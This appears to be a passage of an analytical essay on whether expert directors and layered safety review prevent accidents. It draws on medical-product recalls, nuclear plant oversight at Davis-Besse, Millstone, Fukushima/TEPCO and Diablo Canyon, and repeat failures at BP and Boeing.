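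### Linking directors to recalls

Three cases cannot show how often expert directors help, because a result that a scientist quietly stopped in time rarely leads to a court case. A study of product recalls suggests a way to measure directors' influence, although it examined the number of women on boards rather than scientists. It covered 4,271 recalls of drugs, medical devices and other medical products by 92 listed American firms between 2002 and 2013. The FDA grades recalls from class 1, for defects that could kill or seriously injure, down to class 3.

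After learning of a defect, firms with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than firms with all-male boards, or 35 per cent faster, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. That implies about 80 days for the all-male boards. Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020), in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, found that recalls sped up only when a board had at least two women. They explain this by the difficulty a single director has in shaping a decision that is risky for the firm. That difficulty would apply equally to a lone scientist.

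The method is stronger than most of those used on banks and hospitals. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, explains that the researchers compared each firm with itself as its board changed, as the English patient survey study did. A one standard deviation rise in the share of women on the board was associated with class 1 recalls 16 days faster and 30 per cent more class 3 recalls, about three more per firm over the period. But a firm newly worried about safety might have appointed more women and sped up its recalls for that reason.

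The study did not test scientific expertise. Its eight controls included sales, the number of products and research spending, but not directors' professional training. If the women who joined these boards were more often doctors or scientists than the men already there, their knowledge could explain some of the effect. The research on English hospital boards studied clinicians in a similar way, using deaths as the outcome.

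A fair test of scientist directors could repeat the recall study, but it would have to classify each director's career and measure the time to recall from the first patient injury or bad result, instead of from when the firm learned of the defect. Suppose a firm with an ordinary board learns of a defect on day 50 and recalls the product on day 80. At a second firm, a scientist on the board pushes staff to look harder, so the firm learns of the defect on day 10, spends longer making sure and recalls the product on day 60. By the study's measure the second firm is slower, taking 50 days instead of 30, though its product is off the market 20 days earlier. The date of the first injury or bad result is much harder to establish from a company's records.

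## How do nuclear utilities use expert review, and when has it failed?

A utility can't wait for accidents to learn how safe its reactor is, so it relies on experienced people to look for problems first. In the United States, these reviewers work in layers, from a committee of the plant's own managers up to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If one layer misses a fault, another should catch it.

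Layered review works only if the layers make different mistakes. Suppose four groups each miss one serious fault in ten. If their errors are independent, all four will miss only one fault in 10,000. But if they all rely on the plant's own records, and those records omit 2 per cent of faults, all four will miss about one fault in 50.

### From the plant manager to the regulator

The first layer of review is a committee of department heads, usually chaired by the plant manager, that reviews unplanned shutdowns and proposed changes to equipment and procedures. Its members know the plant better than any outsider, but they are often judging their own work in front of their boss. The committee advises the plant manager, who can overrule it. For years, the licences of many American plants required such disagreements to be reported to senior management and the nuclear review board within a day, but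 the manager still decided.

The nuclear review board looks at the plant from further away. Holtec, owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, names three members of the board there. The chair, Michael Rencheck, used to run the Canadian operator Bruce Power. Edward Callan was a plant manager and vice-president at Exelon, and later led a subcommittee of another utility's review board. Joel Gebbie was chief nuclear officer at American Electric Power. They would be hard to mislead about how a plant runs, but all three rose through nuclear company management and may share the same blind spots.

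Some utilities also have a nuclear committee on the governing board. NextEra Energy, which owns several reactors, lists one alongside its audit and pay committees. Its directors include John Stall, who once ran the company's nuclear division and so meets any definition of an expert director. He may also have to judge practices he helped set up.

Nawah, which runs the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, has two expert bodies. According to Nawah's *Oversight Committees*, the Committee on Nuclear Power has six members with long international experience in the industry. It reports directly to the governing board, meets at least four times a year, inspects the plant, and can act for the board under delegated authority. The Nuclear Safety Review Board advises the chief executive and other senior managers, and its chair briefs the directors on request. The Committee on Nuclear Power gives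 the directors their own specialists, who know when to ask for that briefing.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect every American plant. Utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The teams include engineers on loan from rival utilities, and each plant gets a confidential grade. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that INPO's authority comes from the industry. According to the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO also briefs utilities' governing boards, which compare its view with those of independent oversight groups.

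The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant and has the strongest authority to stop operations, since it can order a reactor to shut down or refuse to let it restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside specialists required by law, advises the NRC and reported in September 2025 on the plan to restart Palisades (NRC, *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports*, 2025).

| Layer | Who sits on it | What it can stop | Basis in American law |
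|---|---|---|---|
| Plant safety committee | Plant manager and department heads | Nothing alone; the plant manager decides | Commitments in NRC-approved plant documents |
| Nuclear review board | Senior specialists, largely from outside the plant | Nothing | NRC-approved documents call for independent review; the form varies |
| Nuclear committee of the governing board | Directors, sometimes with outside advisers | Whatever the board delegates | None |
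| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other utilities | Nothing formally | None; utilities join voluntarily |
| NRC | Government inspectors, engineers and five commissioners | Operation or restart of any reactor | Federal statute |

The industry has chosen not to give its advisers stop authority. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) treats the chain of managers below the chief executive as "the only source of direction" and warns against letting review boards and outside advisers undermine it. This is reasonable because operators need to know who is in charge, and INPO counts unclear authority over reactor safety among the lessons of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. But when the managers themselves are the problem, the advisers can only try to persuade them.

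British law handles this problem differently. Licence Condition 13, which applies to every licensed nuclear site, requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. Five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, approves the committee's terms of reference and can object to any member. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and explain why. American utilities have no equivalent general duty, so their executives can ignore a review board without anyone outside finding out.

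### Davis-Besse and the hole in the reactor head

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Beside it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, was containing it. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped through the hole. GAO (2004), the investigative arm of the US Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue for the American nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

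The cause was boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and left the acid behind on the steel. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, a group of utilities with the same type of reactor warned in 1993 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. One Davis-Besse engineer told the task force he had never read the warning, and another didn't remember that it mentioned damage to the head.

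FirstEnergy owned the plant and ran it through a subsidiary, FENOC, which had a review board. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) includes a timeline of what the board heard. By 1999 rust was clogging the filters of a radiation monitor. Staff blamed leftover Magnaflux, an iron powder that inspectors use to find cracks in metal. In July they told the review board that equipment would need cleaning less often because the powder was clearing. In November an outside laboratory concluded that the particles had probably come from a steam leak. Technicians went from changing the filters monthly to changing them every day or two.

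In 2001 the review board correctly noted that an active leak of reactor coolant was fouling the plant's air coolers. The staff already knew this but had not located the leak, and the board's observation did not make them find it. The NRC task force found that several outside reviewers had noticed the plant's history of leaks without putting the symptoms together. If an expert had asked for a laboratory test of the rust in July 1999, they might have got closer to finding the leak, because the test would have challenged the staff's explanation.

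The review board was also absent when the evidence was visible. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, told regulators at a meeting in August 2002 that staff could inspect the head only during a refuelling shutdown, when the plant was too busy to host the board (transcript in NRC, 2002). He added that a shutdown would probably be a good time to bring some members in, and that few other utilities did so.

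The shutdown of April 2000 was the best chance to find the damage. Engineers saw red, lava-like deposits, a sign of rusting steel, flowing from openings around the head. Workers washed off some of them, but someone removed the cleaning equipment after one day without asking the engineer in charge, and the reactor restarted on schedule. Quality auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head. They had relied on the plant's own report of the problem without looking at the head or the videotapes. This was the same mistake the first group of reviewers had made, and it shows how several layers of review can fail when they rely on the same records.

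Laboratory tests had shown that leaking boric acid solution could corrode about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate it would corrode through the head in about 20 months, slightly less than the time between the shutdowns of April 2000 and February 2002. The actual rate at Davis-Besse is uncertain, but a board that visited between shutdowns could have missed all of the corrosion.

Staff at Davis-Besse had trouble seeing the reactor head properly because they had to look through small openings near its base. In 1990 an engineer proposed cutting larger ones. The plant cancelled the project, revived it in 1994, and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. Managers asked the plant's independent safety engineering group, set up after a 1985 incident, about one of these delays. Mario DeStefano, a FENOC investigator, said the engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the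 work could happen sooner, but then agreed to the delay. The company disbanded the group in 2000.

FENOC's timeline has one entry for the review board and none for FirstEnergy's directors. The directors most likely did not act because nobody told them about corrosion of the head, although a timeline of plant events would not necessarily include everything they heard. The company found that since the mid-1990s its managers had concentrated on production and relied on junior staff to raise concerns. An engineer on FirstEnergy's board could have asked why a plant was changing filters every day instead of every month, but only if the engineer knew about the changes.

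The directors were better placed to see how the company paid its executives and funded the plant, and they could have questioned both without knowing metallurgy. FENOC's investigators found that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering staff fell from 218 to 123, and its engineering budget shrank by almost 60 per cent after inflation.

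The NRC had more power than the other reviewers, but it relied on the same unreliable records and also failed. Its resident inspector learned about the deposits in 2000 but did not tell his supervisor, and the agency regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at a similar plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait until spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002 after the company sent more information. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced that decision. In 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections.

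### How Davis-Besse earned its restart

For its first investigation, published in April 2002, FENOC used a member of its review board to help assess managers' decisions. He knew the plant, but the board had also missed the corrosion. FENOC later asked an outsider, the former NRC official Darrell Eisenhut, to assess the board.

FENOC also set up a restart panel of industry experts and one representative of the local community. Myers said the company would not ask for permission to restart until the panel was comfortable. This gave the experts a kind of authority to stop the restart, but it depended on managers keeping their word. By September 2002, FENOC listed five kinds of oversight, from its own managers to independent outsiders (FENOC 2002).

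The regulator kept the legal power over restart, since NRC (2002) required FENOC to get approval first. The NRC used this power to examine how people at the plant behaved as well as how the equipment worked. NRC (2004) found that FENOC had improved, but several departments answered some staff survey questions more negatively in November 2003 than in March. The inspectors therefore refused to close the related item on the restart checklist.

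FENOC's managers first scored their own readiness using simple averages, so good scores elsewhere could hide a serious weakness in one department. After inspectors objected, the company replaced the averages with a judgement about each item. The reactor restarted in March 2004, two years after workers found the hole. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems that led to the hole.

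INPO's report on Davis-Besse, which leaked to the press, warned that other plants might also be putting production first, according to Ideastream Public Media. In 2003 INPO started sending specialist teams to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors' cooling systems.

### Rebuilding oversight at Millstone

Six years before Davis-Besse, the NRC forced a much larger rebuilding of oversight at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. By the end of March 1996, all three of its reactors were out of service. The owner, Northeast Utilities, had let the plant depart from the design described in its licence documents, and employees who raised concerns had faced retaliation. One of them, the engineer George Galatis, had objected for years to the way the plant moved used fuel, and *Time* put him on its cover that month.

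Millstone had committees of experts before 1996, and its owner's engineers had found some of the problems. But the owner had no way to get unwelcome findings to someone with both the power and the motive to act on them.

The NRC placed Millstone among the plants that could restart only after a vote of the commissioners, then issued two unusual orders. In August 1996 it required an independent team, acceptable to the NRC, to check whether the company's repairs had brought each reactor back into line with its licence. In October it required another outside group to monitor how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns. For this second job the company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which reported to the NRC as well as to the utility, so managers could not hide unfavourable findings from the regulator.

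Northeast Utilities also hired Bruce Kenyon from another utility to run its nuclear business, and its board set up a nuclear committee with a team of outside advisers. Directors could now hear about the plant from people who did not work for its managers.

The commissioners let Unit 3 restart in June 1998 and Unit 2 in April 1999. The company never reopened Unit 1. In 1999 it pleaded guilty to federal charges that included making false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $10 million.

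The new experts arrived at Millstone alongside new executives, close inspection and the enormous cost of three idle reactors, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to its recovery. Their advice had unusual force because the company couldn't earn money from the plant until they and the NRC were satisfied. Most review boards look at a plant that is already running, and the managers who would have to shut it down depend on the money it earns.

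### TEPCO's expert monitors

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had nuclear engineers on its governing board before the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi plant, far above the height it was built to withstand. Sakae Muto, a nuclear engineer on the board, had the staff ask a professional society to study the forecasting method, and TEPCO did not build a higher sea wall in the meantime. In March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

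Japanese judges have disagreed about whether this was negligent. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto and three other former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in 2025 because it did not think the forecast was reliable enough to require action. Muto's training let him see the weaknesses in the forecast. A layperson might have been more alarmed by the number, but perhaps just as alarmed by many forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

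In September 2012 TEPCO set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to advise its board. Dale Klein, a former chairman of the NRC, led it, and Barbara Judge, a former chair of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was his deputy. Its members also included a former prosecutor who had helped investigate the Fukushima disaster. The committee published its assessments and pressed the company to strengthen internal safety oversight, but it had no power to block the company's decisions. In 2015, when TEPCO admitted that it had known for months about contaminated rainwater draining into the sea, the committee publicly criticised the company.

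TEPCO's best hope of running reactors again was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. In September 2020 an employee there used a colleague's identity card to get into the main control room. Inspectors then learned that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken in several places, without adequate substitutes. In March 2021 the Japanese regulator gave these failures its most serious rating. A month later it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. The ban, which made a restart impossible, lasted until December 2023.

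TEPCO's monitoring committee had been working for eight years when the employee borrowed the card. Its members were experts in reactor safety and corporate reform who met occasionally and relied largely on company briefings. Companies also keep the details of plant security secret from most people. An inspector who visited the plant and tested the doors and alarms would have had a better chance of finding these faults than a former regulator in a meeting room. The committee may still have improved other parts of TEPCO, but the regulator imposed the sanction that changed the company's plans.

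Local politicians then held up the restart until late 2025, when the governor of Niigata prefecture gave his consent. In January 2026, TEPCO started Unit 6, the first reactor it had restarted since the disaster. TEPCO had to stop the reactor within days because of an alarm in the control rod system, and tried again in February.

### Advice in public at Diablo Canyon

California's Diablo Canyon plant has a safety panel that works in public, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. It came out of a 1988 legal settlement over how much the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, could charge its customers. The governor, the state attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one of its three members for a three-year term. Members have included Per Peterson, a professor of nuclear engineering, and Robert Budnitz, a former head of research at the NRC.

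The committee visits the plant, reads its documents, holds public meetings nearby and publishes an annual report with the company's responses. Customers pay for it through their electricity bills, but the plant's managers don't choose its members or control what it publishes. It can't order the company to do anything, but residents can read its recommendations and check later whether the company followed them. If Davis-Besse had worked this way, the 2001 remark about an active leak would have been on the public record, and somebody might have asked at the next meeting whether staff had found the source.

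People may be less frank, though, if they expect to read their words in a newspaper, and this is the usual defence of INPO's confidentiality. An engineer on loan to INPO can tell a rival's managers that their control room is sloppy without embarrassing them in public, and the managers have less reason to hide things. A plant can have both public review and INPO inspections, as Diablo Canyon does.

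Diablo Canyon has had no accident that would test the committee. Most American plants have had no serious accident either, with or without such a committee, so the clean record is little evidence that the committee prevents accidents. Its clearest advantage is that outsiders can judge the quality of its work, whereas they learn what most review boards said only after something has gone wrong.

### Who made the industry safer?

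American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since Three Mile Island. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced running nonstop at full power, and since the early 2000s they have averaged about 90 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year for each reactor to fewer than one. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but safety systems have fewer chances to fail in a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly.

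INPO is a strong candidate for the credit because it can reach the people who appoint the chief executive. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired in early 1988. INPO had no power to remove either of them, but the episode shows that an outside technical judgement can matter once it reaches a governing board.

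Financial incentives reinforce this pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if a large accident exhausts the plant's own insurance, every American reactor owner must help pay, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Because one utility's neglect can cost all the others money, they have a reason to criticise each other that ordinary competitors lack. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and BP later appointed a retired admiral from the same nuclear navy to its board.

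INPO's own evidence that its visits work is weaker than it first appears. In its chapter of the NRC report, INPO says that emergency shutdowns caused by generator faults rose from an average of two a year to about five by 2003. It began special visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance had improved. It also made more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to plants where operators were making basic errors, and such errors fell in 2018.

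INPO sends teams when a number looks bad, but unusually bad numbers tend to improve anyway. If the true rate of generator shutdowns stayed at two a year, chance alone would produce a year with five or more about once every 19 years. An organisation tracking 20 such measures would see roughly one false alarm a year, and most would fade with or without a visit. A sustained rise, as INPO reports for the generators, is less likely to be chance. A fair test of whether the visits help would be to send teams to only some of the troubled plants at first and compare them with the rest.

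INPO now monitors plants continuously and gives the weakest the most attention. This is a sensible use of experts, but it makes the effect of their help harder to measure, because the plants that get the most help will usually look worse than those that get the least.

The NRC's contribution is equally hard to separate from INPO's. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, closed badly run plants and made their owners earn permission to restart them. The threat of an NRC shutdown probably makes INPO's private advice more persuasive, and the NRC relies on INPO for work such as accrediting training. The two still write American reports on nuclear safety together, including the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. About half of American reactors also changed hands after states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, and many went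 to companies that specialised in running them. Better training and control-room simulators spread during the same decades.

The case for crediting expert directors with the improvement is the weakest, because companies with very different boards improved, while INPO, the shared insurance and the NRC covered all of them. At Peach Bottom and Millstone the push for change came from outside the boardroom, and at Davis-Besse the company's own experts did not push for it. Directors with nuclear experience may still have helped, since a board has to understand a bad INPO report before it can act on it. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly boards with and without such directors responded to poor grades, but INPO keeps the grades confidential.

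## Did adding safety experts to the board after an accident prevent the next one?

After fatal accidents, BP and Boeing each brought safety specialists closer to the governing board. Both companies then had another serious failure within five years.

An expert can fail to prevent the next accident for reasons that better qualifications would not fix. They may arrive too late to influence the decisions that lead to it. They may not be responsible for checking the part of the company where it happens, or they may be responsible for it but not receive news from the shop floor.

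### What BP's directors heard before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting it. The excess flowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the escaping liquid and vapour caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people and injured about 180.

BP's board had a committee that monitored safety, but no director had a background in refining or in process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. This federal agency, which investigates industrial accidents, also found that executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by a quarter, even though it had three major accidents in 2004.

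At the agency's urging, BP paid for an outside review of safety at its American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the eleven-member panel, which included chemical engineers, a trade union safety specialist and a retired admiral, Frank Bowman. The Baker panel's final report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) described what managers had told the directors' safety committee between 1999 and 2005.

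The committee had heard about the hazard in general terms. The report for 2001 warned that a failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue for the company" and mentioned a long shutdown at Texas City. The report for 2003 mentioned a fire there.

The directors learned much less about individual refineries, because managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company. Suppose each of five refineries has 100 overdue inspections. If four cut the number to 75 and the fifth lets it double to 200, the total is still 500, and a director who sees only the total will think nothing has changed. Between 2002 and 2004, overdue inspections increased at BP's Whiting refinery and leaks increased at its Toledo refinery.

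In the 2002 report, managers said they would monitor overdue inspections and leaks across the company. The committee's later reports discussed neither and instead gave injury rates, which mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Even the report for 2005 stated that BP's safety performance had kept improving, excluding Texas City.

Managers also told the committee that major incidents involving equipment had fallen from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003. The Baker panel objected that such accidents are too infrequent for yearly trends to mean much. But chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in a hundred, so something had probably changed. The change may have been in reporting, since the panel thought BP's refineries were probably not reporting some incidents.

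BP's directors therefore lacked information as well as expertise. A process safety specialist on the committee would have known that injury rates are a poor measure of explosion risk. But any director who had kept the 2002 report could have asked a year later for the missing figures. It is unclear whether anyone did, because the panel never met the directors and relied on the committee's reports, parts of its minutes and a presentation by the company secretary.

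### A monitor for five refineries

The Baker panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to check whether the company was carrying out the panel's advice. In May 2007 the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a chemical engineer who had run research and engineering at the oil company Conoco and had served on the panel. According to BP (2007), Wilson would report to the chair of the board's safety committee, which would publish a report based on his assessment. This arrangement avoided a common weakness of nuclear review boards, whose members often report to the managers they judge. But Wilson could not vote on the board or order work to stop.

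Wilson's remit covered only BP's five American refineries because the review that led to his appointment was limited to them. After the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005) asked for a review of how BP oversaw those refineries. BP wrote the panel's terms to match, and the panel asked for a monitor to follow up its recommendations. According to Claims Journal, BP also set up a new system for keeping its board informed about safety at the refineries.

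By then BP had evidence of trouble elsewhere, because a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska had leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in March 2006. BP could have given Wilson a wider remit or hired a similar monitor for its pipelines and wells, but it did neither.

In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to go beyond a monitor and appoint an independent director with experience of refinery operations and process safety, who would sit on the board's safety committee. BP agreed with the aim but offered other measures, which the agency accepted in 2016. *BP Chairman Vows Improvement, Backs Safety Committee* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007) reported that the chairman, Peter Sutherland, had already told shareholders he remained confident in the board's committees. A month earlier the Baker panel had concluded that the board had not made sure BP had an effective system for managing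 process safety at its refineries.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days.

Hours earlier the crew had tested the cement at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure above it. Pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, a sign that oil or gas was entering the well, but the crew and BP's supervisors accepted a harmless explanation for it and carried on. A presidential commission later found that BP had no standard procedure for running or interpreting this test.

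Wilson had already been at work for three years by then, but his remit covered only refineries, so he had no reason to look at a drilling rig. Even without being on the rig that evening, a monitor with the same powers over drilling could have asked months earlier how crews were supposed to judge a pressure test. That would have given BP a better chance of preventing the accident, but it might not have been enough, because the cement had failed and contractors did much of the work.

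The safety committee's remit covered the whole company, and the board included people who understood oil wells. Tony Hayward, the chief executive, was a geologist, and Andy Inglis, an engineer, sat on the board while running the division that drilled Macondo. But both were also managers answerable for the results of the drilling. BP had an independent monitor for its refineries but no equivalent for its drilling.

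Poor information was also a problem. Hayward told Congress that he had known nothing about the drilling of the well beforehand, and that BP drilled hundreds of wells a year around the world. Injury counts, which had misled directors before Texas City, were still used to measure safety. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work.

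### Admiral Bowman joins the board

BP appointed Bowman to its board in November 2010. He had directed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1996 to 2004 and was the first independent director BP chose mainly for his knowledge of how to run dangerous machinery safely. He had a vote and a seat on the safety committee, and his remit covered all of BP.

Bowman's appointment to BP's board came too late to prevent Deepwater Horizon. He had spent more than a year studying the company as a member of the Baker panel, so BP could have recruited him in 2007. It is less clear that he would have caught the problem. His expertise was in reactors and submarines, so by a strict definition he was not a technical expert in BP's business. But he knew how an organisation that runs dangerous machinery should train people, write procedures and report faults, which probably matters more to a director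 than knowing how to cement a well. A missing test procedure is the kind of gap an officer from the nuclear navy would look for and ask about.

BP's changes went well beyond one board seat. In autumn 2010 its new chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up a central safety division that placed its own specialists in the operating units and had the power to intervene in their work. In 2012 the company hired another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to monitor its drilling reforms for the board's safety committee. BP later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the committee was reviewing figures on leaks, fires and overdue inspections, which had been missing from its reports before 2005. By the time of BP's *Governance report 2017*, the committee's members included Ann Dowling, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cambridge, and Melody Meyer, a former Chevron executive with a long career in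 oil and gas production.

BP has not had another disaster on the scale of Texas City or Deepwater Horizon in the 16 years since. But if its true rate had stayed at one every ten years, it would still have had about a one in five chance of going that long without one. It also had fewer hazards to manage, because it sold the Texas City refinery and another of the five in 2013. And BP had studied accidents like the one at Texas City for 17 years when a similar one happened in September 2022 at the Toledo refinery, also one of the five. Liquid overfilled a vessel, and the fire that followed killed two workers.

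### Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

A chief executive's technical expertise offers little protection if the other directors hear about safety only from the chief executive. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chairman and chief executive, was an aerospace engineer who had spent his whole career at the company, but no board committee was responsible for the safety of its aircraft. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, allowed shareholders to sue the directors for breaching their duty of oversight. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular schedule for discussing aircraft safety, relied on whatever managers chose to report, and had no channel for receiving employees' safety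 complaints.

Boeing's board had begun to change before that ruling. In August 2019 it set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee covering design, manufacture and operation. In October it added John Richardson, another admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. According to The Daily Herald's *Insurers for several current and former Boeing board members will pay millions*, eight of the 13 directors serving at the time of the crashes were due to be gone by January 2022, and six new ones had joined.

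The parties settled in November 2021, and Zurn approved the deal in February 2022. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, less fees, and the directors paid nothing. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight, and to keep at least three directors with "knowledge, experience and/or expertise" in those fields, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the safety committee.

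The Boeing settlement's expertise requirement is so broad that a former airline chief executive with a finance degree could meet it, as could an engineer who had designed mobile phones. Companies can already exaggerate directors' skills, as Shapira and Nili found with cybersecurity, and a broad requirement makes this easier. Boeing's new directors did have substantial experience, but it is unclear whether the settlement was the reason, since most of them had joined before it.

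The more promising part of the settlement gave employees' safety warnings a way to reach the board without managers' support. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* describes a neutral ombudsperson for employees who flagged safety problems and feared retaliation. The ombudsperson reported to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, but could go straight to the directors' safety committee if managers were not dealing with an issue, according to The Ombuds Blog (2021).

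### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died, but the hole beside the passengers could easily have killed someone. The four bolts that should have held the plug were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so a supplier's crew could repair rivets. They closed it without refitting the bolts, and Boeing had no record that anyone had opened it.

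When the mistake happened on the factory floor, the safety committee had existed for more than four years and the settlement had been in force for almost two, so timing does not explain the failure. The committee's formal remit covered both design and manufacturing, so it does not explain the failure either.

Missing shop-floor information is a better explanation. Quality inspectors work from a list of recorded jobs, so they don't inspect a job that nobody recorded. If the directors had asked for an audit of 100 randomly chosen job records, all 100 could have been perfect and the audit would still have missed the unrecorded work. To find it, somebody would have had to walk the line, pick aircraft with signs of recent work and ask to see the paperwork. The auditors at Davis-Besse made a similar mistake when they checked the plant's report on the reactor head instead of the head itself.

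The US Federal Aviation Administration had already asked outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, under a law Congress passed after the crashes. Their February 2024 report drew on surveys and more than 250 interviews, most of them conducted before the blowout. The experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Staff did not always understand Boeing's several systems for reporting concerns, and some doubted they could use them without retaliation. The direct route to the board was useful only if employees such as mechanics in Renton knew about it and trusted it.

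The board had plenty of warnings that production was in trouble, so missing information is not the whole explanation. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, urged the company in 2018 to halt the line because exhausted staff were doing work out of order. He wrote to the directors in February 2019, before the second crash. In 2023 Boeing publicly disclosed two separate manufacturing defects in 737 fuselages. Part of the failure was probably that directors did not press managers hard enough about these problems while the company was trying to build more aircraft. The committee's minutes could show whether they did, but Boeing does not publish them.

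*How Not to Organize In-House Experts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, offers another explanation, that Boeing had experts but put some in the wrong roles and undervalued people who understood a whole process. The door plug fits this argument well because each crew did its own job and nobody was responsible for the plug as a whole. However, the article's field research was done at a different aeronautical organisation, and its case about Boeing relies on government investigations. If the article is right, a specialist on the board could do little until managers reorganised the company's own experts.

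After the blowout, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. Engineers now hold both of Boeing's top positions. Steven Mollenkopf, an electrical engineer, became chairman in 2024, and Kelly Ortberg, a mechanical engineer, became chief executive that August. In December 2025 Boeing bought most of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the MAX's fuselages.

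The safety committee has given directors better legal protection since 2019. Shareholders who sued over the crashes won a large settlement from a board that had no such committee, while the later suit over the door plug failed because the board had one. Evidence that the committee made passengers safer is much harder to find.

| Oversight added after an accident | Remit | Next serious failure | Most likely limit |
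|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, BP's monitor (2007) | Five American refineries | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Remit |
| Bowman, BP director (2010) | The whole company | Toledo refinery fire, 2022, after he had left the board | Unclear |
| Boeing's safety committee (2019) and settlement (2022) | Design, manufacture and operation of aircraft | Door plug, 2024 | Information, and perhaps a reluctance to slow production |

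### What two notorious cases cannot prove

BP and Boeing are famous because they failed again, so judging by them may understate how useful experts are. Suppose 400 companies have a major accident and half of them respond by adding a safety expert to the board, which halves their chance of another accident within ten years from 20 per cent to 10. The companies with experts will have 20 repeat accidents and the others will have 40. Anyone who studies only the 20 will see that every company had an expert and may conclude that experts are useless, although they prevented 20 accidents.

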